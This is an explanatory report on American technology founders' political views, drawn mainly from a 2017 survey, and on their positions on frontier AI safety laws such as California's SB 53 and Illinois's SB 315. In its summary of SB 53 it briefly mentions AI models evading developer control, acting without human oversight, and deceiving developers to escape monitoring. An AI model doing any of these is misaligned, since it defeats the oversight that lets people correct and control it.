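# The political views of technology entrepreneurs and their positions on AI regulation

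## Who are the technology entrepreneurs, and what AI rules are they arguing about?

Technology entrepreneurs, or founders for short, are people who founded or run technology companies. In the United States they fund campaigns, advise presidents and lobby on the laws that govern their own industry. Since about 2023 they have openly disagreed about whether government should impose rules on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems to prevent disasters. Some founders ask for such rules and others work hard to stop them. Researchers who surveyed American founders found a mix of views that fits neither major party, liberal on social questions and on taxing the rich but hostile to much regulation of business. Founders' positions on AI rules can't be inferred directly from that finding, because "tech" covers people with quite different stakes in the matter, and rules against AI disasters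 differ in kind from the regulation that the surveys mostly covered. Nearly all the evidence is American, and it may not hold for founders in Europe or China.

### Five groups behind one word

*Rewriting the Californian Ideology*, an American Affairs essay sympathetic to the industry, counts academics, policymakers, journalists and scientists as "tech" alongside the people who build software. That definition is too broad for questions about AI law, where at least five groups need to be considered separately.

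Start-up founders have put their working lives, and often most of their wealth, into one young company. Few train large AI models. Many build products on models they rent from a bigger company, so a rule on model developers affects them indirectly, through the price or availability of those models.

Investors here are venture capitalists and their firms, which buy shares in young companies and usually hold stakes in many at once. According to American Affairs, nine firms took in nearly half of all the capital that American venture funds raised in 2024. Newspapers may therefore be reporting the opinion of a few partners when they describe the views of Silicon Valley's investors. People also move between the groups. Balaji Srinivasan, who argues for founding new digital nations, is both an entrepreneur and an investor, and Vice President JD Vance is a former venture capitalist.

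The heads of frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable models, are often founders too, but safety rules would bind their companies first. Some of them still ask for rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Karpf, a critic of the industry, adds that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A lab head's support for regulation is hard to interpret because it can be both sincere and profitable.

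AI researchers study how the models work and what they might do. Some hold university posts and have no product to sell, while others receive salaries and shares from the labs. The same person can move through several of these roles. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) recounts that Amodei began as a biologist, entered AI in 2014 and was working on its risks by 2016, well before Anthropic existed.

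The remaining group, by far the largest, is ordinary technology employees, who write code, sell software and maintain computer systems. They do not carry a founder's risk, and their interests directly conflict with a founder's on some questions, such as how easily an employer may dismiss staff, so a survey of founders is not evidence of employees' views.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

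A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Legislators use the amount of arithmetic that goes into training as a stand-in for capability, because nobody can measure capability reliably before a model exists. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including those used in later fine-tuning. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the heavier duties only on a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Because a fixed number of operations becomes outdated as computing gets cheaper, the law requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year from 2027.

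Catastrophic risk, in general use, is the chance that AI causes mass death, enormous damage or a lasting loss of human control. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

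This definition fits poorly with what people fear. Fifty casualties is far short of human extinction, the outcome some researchers have in mind. Yet the law would not cover mass unemployment or the slow spread of falsehoods, however large the harm, because neither is a single incident of the listed kinds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules and proposals by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that current US bills all use similar thresholds of roughly 50 to 100 deaths or $1 billion. The European Union also counts large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

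### The rules, from lightest to heaviest

Frontier AI safety rules place legal duties on developers of frontier models and are meant to reduce catastrophic risk. When a founder is reported as "for" or "against" AI regulation, it matters a great deal which rules the founder had in mind.

The lightest rule is a duty to publish a safety plan. Under SB 53, a large developer must write a "frontier AI framework", put it on its website and follow it. The developer decides which capabilities would count as dangerous and how it would respond. An analysis prepared for the California State Assembly noted that an earlier draft of the bill set no particular standard for the plans. A company may therefore publish a modest plan, but if it doesn't follow the plan it publishes, the attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

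Incident reporting and whistleblower protection go further, because they bring out facts that a company might prefer to keep to itself. California law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law also forbids developers to punish employees for warning the authorities of a catastrophic danger, but it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address such risks, so most of a lab's workforce gains no new protection.

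Neither duty lets the public check whether a company's account of itself is true. Outside audits are meant to do that, and the first American law to require them is Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. From 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, and it then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, according to a law firm's guide, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Technology trade groups objected that no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards yet exist. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) answers that the delay until 2028 leaves time to create them, and that the audit is modest because it checks only whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether the framework is any good. Under a bill in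 Congress, a federal official would license and oversee the auditors, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026).

Legal liability, by contrast, applies mainly after harm has occurred. If a developer owes the public a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid injuring others, people injured by its carelessness can sue for damages. Existing law had not settled whether AI companies owe this duty when Reason (2025) discussed two lawsuits over teenagers who killed themselves after forming attachments to chatbots. Legislators could settle the question by statute. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Liability leaves a company free to choose its own precautions, which appeals to people who dislike detailed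 rules. It works less well for very large disasters, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

Under pre-release approval, the government decides whether a model can be released to the public. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would make developers submit advanced systems to a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Nobody could deploy a system without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to the text at congress.wiki. Licensing is a similar approach that requires a developer to get official permission to do the work at all. OpenAI itself openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS. A softer variant appeared in September 2026, when senators were drafting a bill that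 would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe and let the company challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays the terms from Reuters.

Limits on training are the most restrictive kind of rule, because they restrict what a company may build even if it never sells the result. Amodei proposes legislation with "speed limits" against full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own more capable successors with less and less human involvement. He argues that capabilities are advancing faster than the ability to control them, and that slower progress would give safety work time to catch up. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Karpf accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but does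 not want the companies in it to set the pace.

The order is rough, since a licence that officials grant to every applicant would burden a developer less than a strict liability rule. Still, it matches what has become law so far. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had frontier AI statutes, all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS found that the more burdensome state proposals had failed, including the requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047 that developers be able to shut a model down completely.

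Another dispute is over whether the federal government or the states should write the rules. Preemption means that a federal law or order overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. The Senate draft would preempt state AI laws and create strong federal powers, while the Trump administration has sought preemption with a light national framework. So a founder who favours preemption may want either strict national rules or almost none.

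### Why safety rules differ from economic regulation

Most surveys of founders ask about a different kind of regulation, which governs dealings between people who have chosen to deal with each other. Labour rules govern whom an employer may dismiss and whether it must bargain with a union. Price rules cap what a company may charge. Market-entry rules restrict who may trade, as when a city limits the number of taxis. The standard market objection to all these rules is that competition protects people better, because a worker can find another employer and a passenger another driver.

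That objection does not apply easily to catastrophic risk. The victims of a biological weapon built with a model's help would mostly not be customers of the company that trained the model, so they could not have taken their business elsewhere. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and many who otherwise trust markets accept it as a reason for government to act. A founder could therefore consistently oppose unions and price caps while supporting safety testing. The 2017 survey of technology founders by David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra covered dismissals and unions, and it shows at most a lasting attitude that may or may not extend to AI.

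The two sorts of rule overlap in places. Consumer protection, which founders in that survey also tended to view sceptically, includes much of product safety. Licensing is a safety rule that also restricts market entry, because a company without a licence cannot compete. Even an audit costs a small company a larger share of its income than a large one. Proponents of AI rules are therefore often accused of regulatory capture, the bending of regulation to serve the firms it is meant to control. Amodei acknowledges having faced this charge for advocating such rules. Exemptions by size weaken the charge but do not fully answer it. A start-up that trains no frontier model has no duties under SB 53, but one that trains such a model and earns under $500 million must still publish a basic report on it and disclose critical incidents. Most founders therefore face labour law as a daily expense but are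 not directly subject to frontier AI law.

### The Californian Ideology

People were explaining the industry's politics by a general dislike of government before any of these laws existed. The best-known source of this explanation is *The Californian Ideology*, an essay by two media theorists in London, Barbrook and Cameron (1995), which described a blend of cybernetics, free-market economics and the libertarianism of the 1960s counter-culture. They argued that its believers expected technology to dissolve the power of the state and forgot that public money had paid for much of the computer industry. The magazine *Mute* published the essay on 1 September 1995, though American Affairs dates it to 1992 and Uluorta and Quill (2022), in *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, date it to 1996, which fits a version in the journal *Science as Culture*. The essay is a weak guide to founders in particular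 because it groups skilled employees and entrepreneurs in a single "virtual class". Barbrook and Cameron also interviewed no one for it. Barbrook told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that they were too busy setting up a master's course to do research in the Bay Area and worked from books, the internet and magazines, especially *Wired*.

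## What do technology founders believe about politics?

Barbrook and Cameron described the industry's politics without interviewing anyone who worked in it, and two decades later there was still little hard evidence. Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, told Gelfand (2020), in *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*, that people talked a great deal about technology elites' beliefs but had no data on them. In February 2017 he surveyed founders with the political scientist David Broockman and the journalist Gregory Ferenstein. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2018), published in the American Journal of Political Science in 2019, reports that most founders supported higher taxes on the rich and were socially liberal, but were about as hostile to regulation as Republican donors.

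### Who took part

The researchers drew a random sample of 8,499 people listed in 2013 as founders or chief executives on Crunchbase, a database of technology companies and the people behind them. They tested questions on small parts of this sample, registered their predictions in advance, and then contacted a separate group of 4,245. They received 691 responses, a rate of 16%, and set aside 88 from people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Nearly everyone answered in the last week of February 2017, about a month after Donald Trump became president. The most common kind of respondent was a millionaire who had founded a technology company of roughly 100 employees and still ran it.

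In the same week, the researchers surveyed 1,152 donors to Democratic or Republican campaigns, deliberately including many of the very largest. They also surveyed 1,636 members of the public, with quotas for education, gender, race and party. Only 4.4% of the public sample, or about 70 people, were millionaires, so the comparisons between founders and other rich Americans rely on a small sample of the latter.

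Most of the policy questions formed four scales. The social scale covered same-sex marriage, abortion, gun control and the death penalty. Globalism covered free trade, immigration and how much attention America should pay to problems overseas. Redistribution covered taxes on high incomes, spending on the poor and universal healthcare. The regulation scale covered whether Uber should follow the same rules as taxis, whether gig workers should have the protections of regular employees, whether it is too hard to fire people, and whether regulation of business does more harm than good. It also included separate questions on drones, self-driving cars and how internet companies store data. These last three were the survey's closest questions to the safety of new technology, and none concerned catastrophic risks.

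### Liberal on most questions

Founders leaned heavily towards the Democrats, with 61.3% identifying as Democrats and 14.1% as Republicans. In the 2016 presidential election, 75.2% supported Hillary Clinton and 8.8% supported Donald Trump. Almost all (96%) favoured same-sex marriage, 82% supported gun control, 79% regarded abortion as a matter of personal choice, and 67% opposed the death penalty.

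The founders differed more from ordinary Democrats on trade and immigration. About 87% thought free trade agreements were a good thing, and 56% wanted more immigration, 15 points more than among Democrats in the public sample. When asked to choose between protecting American jobs and using trade to raise living standards overseas, 44% chose the latter.

The answers on taxes were perhaps the most surprising, since many respondents would have had to pay more. Of the respondents, 76% supported higher taxes on people earning over $250,000, and 83% supported them on people earning over $1 million. Universal healthcare was supported by 82%, even if it meant raising taxes. On federal spending on the poor, 59% wanted more and only 6% wanted less. In one trial survey, when asked to choose the three issues that mattered most to them, founders were more likely than the public to name areas such as education,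 the environment, infrastructure and healthcare.

Founders can support redistribution without wanting equality, however. In *A deeper look at Silicon Valley's long-term politics*, a commentary for Brookings, the Washington research institute, Ferenstein reports that 80% of the founders would put economic growth ahead of policies that ensured equality but slowed growth. He also says founders are unusually concerned about the gap between rich and poor, but his figures for founders (21%) and Democrats (19%) barely differ. Founders mostly seem to have wanted a larger economy and a tax system that passed some of the gains to people at the bottom.

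### Conservative on regulation

Founders disagreed with most Democrats on labour law. Among founders, 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers and wanted the government to make it easier, about 50 points more than among Democratic donors. Most Democrats, both donors and members of the public, wanted the government to make firing harder. Founders were also more likely to want labour unions to have less influence, at 74% compared with 33% of ordinary Democrats and 18% of Democratic donors. Some 70% of founders opposed regulating Uber strictly like a taxi company, about 30 points more than among Democrats.

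The online appendix to *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* lists the founders' average on each scale and every other group's difference from it. The other groups' averages below are the sum of the two. All scales run from 0 to 1. Higher numbers mean more liberal answers in the first three rows and more conservative answers in the last.

| Scale | Founders | Democratic donors | Democrats in the public | Republicans in the public | Republican donors |
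|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberalism on social issues | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Globalism | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Support for redistribution | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Opposition to regulation | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.65 |

Founders were more opposed to regulation than ordinary Republicans and nearly as opposed as Republican donors. Their average score was 0.60, not far above the middle of a scale on which a founder who objected to every rule in the questionnaire would have scored 1. The researchers' phrase "very conservative" is fair as a comparison with Democrats, but it overstates how much regulation founders would abolish.

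In the table, technology elites were also clearly more liberal than Democratic voters on social issues and globalism, but the two groups were level on redistribution, where Democratic donors were well to the left of both. Malhotra told Gelfand that technology elites are more liberal than traditional Democrats on all three, a claim that has spread with the survey but is wrong about redistribution.

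### The liberaltarian combination

The scales show group averages, and an average could hide two camps, one liberal on everything and the other conservative on everything. So the researchers also asked each person to pick one of four statements about tight regulation of business and taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes. The percentages choosing each were:

| Position | Founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Democrats in the public | Republicans in the public | Millionaires in the public |
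|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly and redistribute | 17.9 | 62.6 | 2.8 | 53.8 | 28.8 | 31.8 |
| Redistribute without tight regulation | 60.1 | 34.7 | 20.9 | 36.3 | 34.5 | 30.3 |
| Regulate tightly without redistributing | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| Neither | 19.3 | 1.5 | 74.7 | 3.9 | 27.4 | 28.8 |

Malhotra (2023), in *Silicon Valley Liberal-tarians*, calls founders' mix of political views "liberal-tarianism", and "liberaltarian" has become the usual label for people who favour taxing the wealthy to fund social programmes but oppose tight regulation of business. Sam Altman publicly held a version of this view before he was known for AI. When he was president of Y Combinator, a programme that trains and funds start-ups, he told Ferenstein that the government could give everyone a basic income, funded mainly by taxes on the most successful, though he had not worked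 out the cost. Ferenstein's article in City Journal presents this as an alternative to trying to eliminate inequality through regulation.

The label "liberaltarian" fits three founders in five. Almost one in five gave the standard conservative answer, and slightly fewer gave the standard Democratic one. About a third of Democratic donors and of ordinary voters in both parties also chose the liberaltarian position, but founders were the only one of these groups in which a majority did.

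The word "tightly" also makes the result harder to interpret. Someone who wants moderate regulation would have to reject the two statements that call for tight regulation, and would then be counted with people who want hardly any. The 79% of founders who rejected tight regulation might therefore include many who would accept a light rule, such as a duty to publish a safety plan.

### Why "libertarian" fits badly

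In the survey, 23.5% of founders agreed that they would like to live in a society where the government provides only national defence and police protection, so that people are "left alone to earn whatever they could", compared with 68.4% of Republican donors. The researchers took this statement from earlier work on wealthy Americans to test whether founders are libertarians, as journalists and some scholars had long claimed. Very few founders in the pilot surveys had called themselves libertarians.

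Ferenstein saw the same thing at a 2015 rally in San Francisco, where Rand Paul, a Republican senator with libertarian views who was preparing to run for president, spoke. The audience applauded Paul's attack on mass surveillance but went quiet when he asked who belonged to the "leave-me-alone coalition", a line that usually won him cheers.

Malhotra later said that over 75% of founders explicitly rejected libertarian ideology, which goes slightly further than the question supports. The statement founders were asked about describes a minimal state with no public schools or welfare, and many people who call themselves libertarians would want a larger one. Disagreeing with the statement shows only that a person is not a libertarian of the strictest kind.

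The comparison with other groups also supports the "not libertarian" reading less than it first appears to. Founders were between four and five times as likely to agree with the statement as politically active Democrats in their own party, since only 5.1% of Democratic donors agreed. But 43.8% of ordinary Democrats and 62.5% of ordinary Republicans agreed too. It is hard to believe that nearly half of Democratic voters want to abolish public healthcare for the old, especially since they scored 0.80 on redistribution. Many of them probably responded to the appealing words about being left alone to earn. If so, the item is a poor measure of ideology in the general public, and founders' low agreement may partly reflect more careful reading. Founders' support for specific taxes that they would have to pay themselves is better evidence against the libertarian label.

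### Non-response and failed companies

One in six people the researchers contacted replied. That is better than the 7% response rate in the donor survey, but it leaves room for error, since founders who answer questions about politics may differ from those who don't. Stanford academics ran the survey a month into Trump's presidency, which might have made his opponents more likely to respond.

Respondents' companies had raised similar amounts of money to those in the whole sample, and the average answers barely changed when the researchers weighted them to match the sample's known characteristics. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that Crunchbase records, and those do not include political views. Campaign finance records offer an outside check on party loyalty, though not on attitudes to firing or taxis. They show that people in the industry had for years given more to Democrats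 than to Republicans.

A modest response bias could overturn the claim that most founders are liberaltarians. If 60% of those who replied chose redistribution without tight regulation, 48% support among those who did not reply would be enough to bring the whole group down to an even split. For founders to be no different from Democratic donors, support among those who did not reply would have to be about 30%, half the level among those who did. That is possible but would need a much stronger bias, so the finding that founders differ from Democratic donors is more reliable than the finding that most are liberaltarians.

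The researchers acknowledge that founders of closed companies were less likely to be in the results, probably because their e-mail addresses no longer worked. The sample came from a 2013 list and the survey took place four years later, long enough for many start-ups to fail. The effect on the findings is hard to guess. People whose companies survived may have more faith that markets reward merit, which would make founders as a whole look keener on markets than they are. But leaving out founders who blame regulators for their company's failure would have the opposite effect.

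The list also leaves out anyone who first founded a company after 2013. OpenAI, Anthropic and most of today's AI start-ups were founded later than that. Accounts of how the list was compiled also differ. Broockman and colleagues call Crunchbase a professionally run database, Ferenstein describes it in City Journal as user-generated, and Malhotra traces the list to companies' official filings about their first large round of venture capital. If Malhotra's description is right, founders who never raised such money could not have been selected. All the answers date from one week in 2017. By 2023, Malhotra suspected that founders had moved to the right on some newer issues, but he had no survey evidence.

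### Do founders believe that technology solves social problems?

Founders are usually portrayed as people who are socially liberal, dislike regulation, and believe technology can fix what is wrong with society. That last belief matters for AI, because a person who expects technology to cure diseases and end poverty has a reason to resist anything that delays it. The 2017 survey does not measure this belief, since none of its scales for policy views or underlying values deals with the benefits of technology. A founder could give the typical answer to every question and still think that smartphones have made society worse.

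Ferenstein's *Silicon Valley's new politics of optimism, radical idealism and bizarre loyalties* (The Guardian, 2015) describes his survey of 129 founders and executives, whom he reached through Crunchbase. Almost every founder thought great education alone could solve most or all problems, including violence and party conflict. They also firmly believed that military enemies could settle their disputes through dialogue alone. Ferenstein concluded that Silicon Valley's elite regard information as a cure for almost everything.

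The answers support a narrower conclusion. Education is an old remedy that governments mostly provide and pay for, and many teachers would give the same answer without any special faith in software. Ferenstein also surveyed 595 other Americans, but the Guardian article includes no figures for their answers to these questions, so readers cannot tell whether founders are unusual.

Ferenstein's later article in City Journal, based on 147 founders, reports that most believed change is inherently positive over the long run. This is closer to optimism about technology, though "change" could mean many things. The sample was also not fully random, because he added a few billionaires and famous names to the randomly chosen founders. He put his questions on inequality to only 12 to 14 people, all of whom thought that an economy that rewarded people purely by their contribution would be unequal. He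 argues that such a clear consensus makes the small number acceptable, but it does not make the group representative.

Where the questions were plainer, the answers agree with the 2017 survey. Some 59% of the 147 supported a legal requirement to have health insurance, against 21% of self-identified libertarians, and 62% said that individual decisions affect many other people, a reason for government to intervene. Party figures from the small polls are less reliable. Ferenstein said at a 2016 event, recorded in Brookings' *Silicon Valley's Influence on the Democratic Party* (2016), that 3% of the 129 founders, or about four people, identified as Republican. The larger 2017 survey found 14.1%. Small samples vary, and the two polls may have treated people who lean towards a party differently, so the gap does not necessarily mean that founders changed parties.

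At the same event, Ferenstein offered a theory that would connect the three parts of the portrait. He said founders call themselves optimists, meaning they believe change makes things better in the end. In his account, they want government to invest in citizens through research, education and immigration, and they oppose unions and regulators because these slow change down. Their dislike of regulation would then follow from their faith in progress. The theory is plausible and would help explain opposition to AI rules, but he built it from interviews. When he set it out again after the 2017 survey, he supported "radical optimism" with a quotation from Reid Hoffman, a founder of LinkedIn, and with figures on unions, firing and economic growth. Those figures are consistent with optimism, but they would look the same if founders simply found unions a nuisance.

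The Foundation for American Innovation's *Entrepreneur Survey on Regulatory Threats to Emerging Technologies* (2017), which Ferenstein wrote with Garrett Johnson, reports that 73% of founders wanted the government to err on the side of innovation with self-driving cars, accepting more risk for faster progress. Founders were divided over whether the government should be able to restrict or ban certain technologies, but they liked rules that required companies to inform their customers. For example, 72% wanted Congress to override a federal restriction on a company that told customers about their genetic risk of disease, and support for access rose to 86% when companies would have to explain how uncertain the evidence was.

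This preference for disclosure over prohibition resembles the approach of the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed, but little can be concluded from the resemblance. Two groups that promote the technology industry's interests or ideas sponsored the poll, and the published results are labeled preliminary and omit the number of founders who took part. Also, a warning on a genetic test protects the buyer but not other people.

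### Typical founders and billionaires

Most arguments about what the technology industry believes concern people far richer than the respondents to these surveys. The companies in the 2017 survey had raised more than $19.6 billion in total, an average of nearly $30 million per respondent, but the median respondent's company had raised only somewhere above $1 million. The 100 richest people in technology were worth $1.08 trillion that year, an average of almost $11 billion each.

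*A class for itself?* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021) compared 49,790 tweets from the 30 members of the list who had verified English-language Twitter accounts with the same number from a random sample of American users. It also examined the mission statements of 60 charitable foundations and 17 letters from billionaires who had promised to give away at least half their wealth. A computer program counted words on chosen themes, without accounting for context or grammar.

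The billionaires wrote about merit in more than twice as many tweets as ordinary users did, 4,633 against 2,267, and used more positive language about the future. Some of this difference must arise because the billionaires tweet as the public face of a company, while ordinary users tweet as private individuals. Technology billionaires and other very rich people promised about equally often to make the world a better place. In the foundations' statements the most prominent words, apart from "foundation" itself, were "education" and "research", while "government" and "state" did not make the top 50. Education was also the remedy in Ferenstein's poll. The evidence therefore suggests that rich technologists are optimistic and put great trust in learning, but it does not show that they believe technology by itself solves social problems. Weber (2026) argues in *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying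 in Silicon Valley* that this idealism is fading, but no earlier measurement is precise enough to test the claim against.

The researchers acknowledge that public relations staff may write some of the tweets and that only half of the 100 people are American. They also acknowledge that the themes and emotions they had expected to distinguish billionaires from other users explained only about 5% of the variation between the two groups.

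The very rich once resembled other founders, at least in their party politics. Broockman and colleagues found that technology entrepreneurs who had ever been among the 400 wealthiest Americans had long given more to Democrats than to Republicans. By 2025, several of the most famous had embraced conservative populism. Fortune (2025) quotes Lenny Siegel, a former mayor of Mountain View in Silicon Valley, who thought the shift involved only "a handful of people who've gotten the attention". But Siegel and others in the article were contrasting these leaders with the valley's workforce, so their comments don't directly describe the typical founder, who belongs to neither group.

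Donations show which party a billionaire prefers, but not whether he or she wants higher taxes or weaker unions. A survey could ask about those views, but billionaires are hard to recruit. Brockmann and colleagues approached all 100 people on their list and obtained only one face-to-face interview.

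## Do founders oppose regulation from conviction or self-interest?

Founders might oppose regulation because they believe markets work better without it, or because it costs them money. The reason matters for AI because a founder with a principled objection may fight a rule that costs the company nothing, while one protecting profits should lose interest when the rule applies to somebody else. Broockman and colleagues used their 2017 survey to try to distinguish these motives, and concluded that conviction explains at least part of founders' hostility to regulation.

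The researchers' argument draws on studies of ordinary voters, which trace people's views on particular policies to predispositions (lasting values or attitudes, such as trust in markets). People with similar predispositions tend to go into similar work, so the leaders of an industry may share opinions that their wealth alone would not predict. On this account, founders think highly of markets and entrepreneurs to begin with. When the researchers registered this prediction, they also listed founders' financial interest in light regulation as a cause alongside conviction.

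The researchers also checked simpler explanations, since founders are richer and better educated than most Americans, and about a third of those in the survey lived in California. Among people of similar age, gender, education and income, founders still scored 0.20 higher than ordinary Democrats on the 0-to-1 scale of opposition to regulation, compared with 0.24 before the adjustment. Millionaires in the public sample also scored 0.20 lower than founders. The gap with Democrats was about as large among people who shared a zip code, although that estimate was much less precise. Neither wealth nor location can account for most of the difference. Founders might still have been thinking of their own industry, so the researchers designed several tests of that possibility.

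### Uber and the florists

Uber's surge pricing raises fares when demand is high. The researchers asked a random half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to do this on a holiday, and asked the other half whether it was fair for flower sellers to raise their prices on a holiday. Economists had used the flower question in 1990 to compare American and Soviet attitudes to markets. If founders were only defending their own industry, they should have been more forgiving of Uber than of the flower sellers.

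Founders were about as likely to call Uber's pricing fair (93%) as the florists' (96%). Among ordinary voters, only 43% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans accepted Uber's prices, and 38% and 42% accepted the florists'. Founders who identified as Democrats answered almost exactly as other founders did. Malhotra told Gelfand that the result reflects genuine values and not just a wish for higher profits in the technology industry.

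The experiment shows that founders accept high prices in a trade where they have no stake. It is a poorer test of whether they also favour their own industry, because 93% leaves little room for extra loyalty to appear. There may have been some, since Republican donors were 16 points less likely to accept Uber's pricing than the florists', and Democratic donors 14 points, while the difference among founders was only 3 points. The questions were also about fairness, not law, and a person can find a price unfair without wanting the government to cap it.

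### Regulation of other industries

In a second experiment, people said how far they agreed that government regulation "does more harm than good", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Some read a version about business in general, and others read one about technology, finance or pharmaceuticals. Compared with the general version, founders' agreement rose by 0.28 points for technology and fell by 0.50 for finance and 0.37 for pharmaceuticals. Adding such changes to each group's starting point gives these averages:

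| Group | Business in general | Technology | Finance | Pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 2.61 | 2.89 | 2.11 | 2.24 |
| Democratic donors | 1.67 | 2.13 | 1.35 | 1.59 |
| Democrats in the public | 2.58 | 2.77 | 2.38 | 2.48 |

The researchers concluded that founders shared an opinion held by many Americans, that regulation did more harm in technology than elsewhere. The founders' answers alone could suggest self-interest, since they thought regulation most harmful in their own industry. But Democratic donors reacted even more strongly to the word "technology", and ordinary Democrats moved in the same direction, although most people in both groups had no technology company to protect.

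The same figures fit poorly with the claim that founders are unusually hostile to regulation. Founders were barely more inclined than ordinary Democrats to call regulation of business in general harmful, and less inclined to say so of regulation in finance and pharmaceuticals. They also distinguished more between industries, with a gap of 0.78 points between technology and finance. That was twice the gap among ordinary Democrats, but no larger than the gap among Democratic donors. Founders differ from Democratic voters much more on specific questions about firing, unions and taxis than on regulation in general.

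For the third test, the researchers asked whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease in three technological areas (drones, self-driving cars and the way internet companies handle data) and three others (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). They scored the answers 0 for "increase", 0.5 for "stay the same" and 1 for "decrease". They then used regression, a statistical method that can separate several influences on an answer.

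Democrats, here a mix of donors and ordinary voters, averaged 0.200 on the three non-technology industries. Founders averaged 0.083 more, so they were somewhat more opposed to regulation even outside their own industry. On technology, the Democrats' average was 0.053 higher and the founders' was 0.065 higher. If founders were giving their own industry special protection, their increase should have been clearly larger than the Democrats'. The difference of 0.012 (the interaction) is so small that it could easily be due to chance.

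Given the sample size, a small extra effect could still exist, perhaps as large as about 0.04, or half the general difference between founders and Democrats. The researchers thought of this comparison only after a reviewer's comment, so it was not among their registered predictions. They expected self-interest to show in one test they did register, on tax breaks for technology companies and for other companies, but the published article does not report the result.

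### Founders as employers

Founders' answers about florists and oil companies help to rule out loyalty to the technology industry as the explanation, but founders also set prices and hire staff, so they may benefit when sellers and employers in general are not regulated. The researchers came closest to testing this by asking half of each group about unions in private companies and the other half about unions of government workers. Among founders, 76% wanted private-sector unions to have less influence, and 72% wanted the same for government workers' unions, which founders do not bargain with. Founders still have some interest in government workers' unions because taxpayers pay those workers' wages, but it is much weaker than their interest in private-sector unions.

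Founders also doubted that government does things well. They rated publicly funded programmes 0.44 points higher on a five-point scale if the private sector ran them, whereas Democratic donors preferred government-run programmes by 1.29 points. Most founders have nothing obvious to gain from a private body running a welfare scheme, so conviction seems a likelier explanation for this preference than for their answers on firing.

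The measure of the main predisposition is weaker because it relies on a single question, about whether entrepreneurs and other people with new ideas get too much credit compared with ordinary people who work hard. On a 0-to-1 scale of esteem for entrepreneurs, founders averaged 0.60, ordinary voters in both parties 0.35 and Republican donors 0.62. Founders were rating their own occupation, so some of the difference between them and ordinary voters may be pride.

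The researchers' figures also allow a rough estimate of how much this esteem explains. Among the general public, people with the highest esteem for entrepreneurs scored 0.25 higher on opposition to regulation than people with the lowest. If the same relationship holds for founders, their greater esteem would account for about a quarter of the gap between them and ordinary Democrats (0.06 of 0.24). The real share may be larger, because a single question is a crude measure of an attitude. Still, most of the gap may have other explanations, including other beliefs about markets and the experience of running a company.

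### Students who had not yet founded a company

If founders' convictions come before their financial interest, people heading for the technology industry should already share them before they own a stake in it. In March 2018 the researchers put the same questions to undergraduates at Stanford, the American university that produces the most technology founders. They heard from 158 computer science students and 76 biology students, about half of those invited in each subject.

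Fifty-seven percent of the computer science students chose redistribution without tight regulation, close to the founders' 60%, compared with 39% of the biology students. The computer science students' answers to the pricing questions were also almost identical to the founders'. Among them, 94% accepted the florists' prices and 93% accepted Uber's, compared with 81% and 72% of the biology students. Both groups of students attended the same university and studied a science, so neither factor can explain the difference between them.

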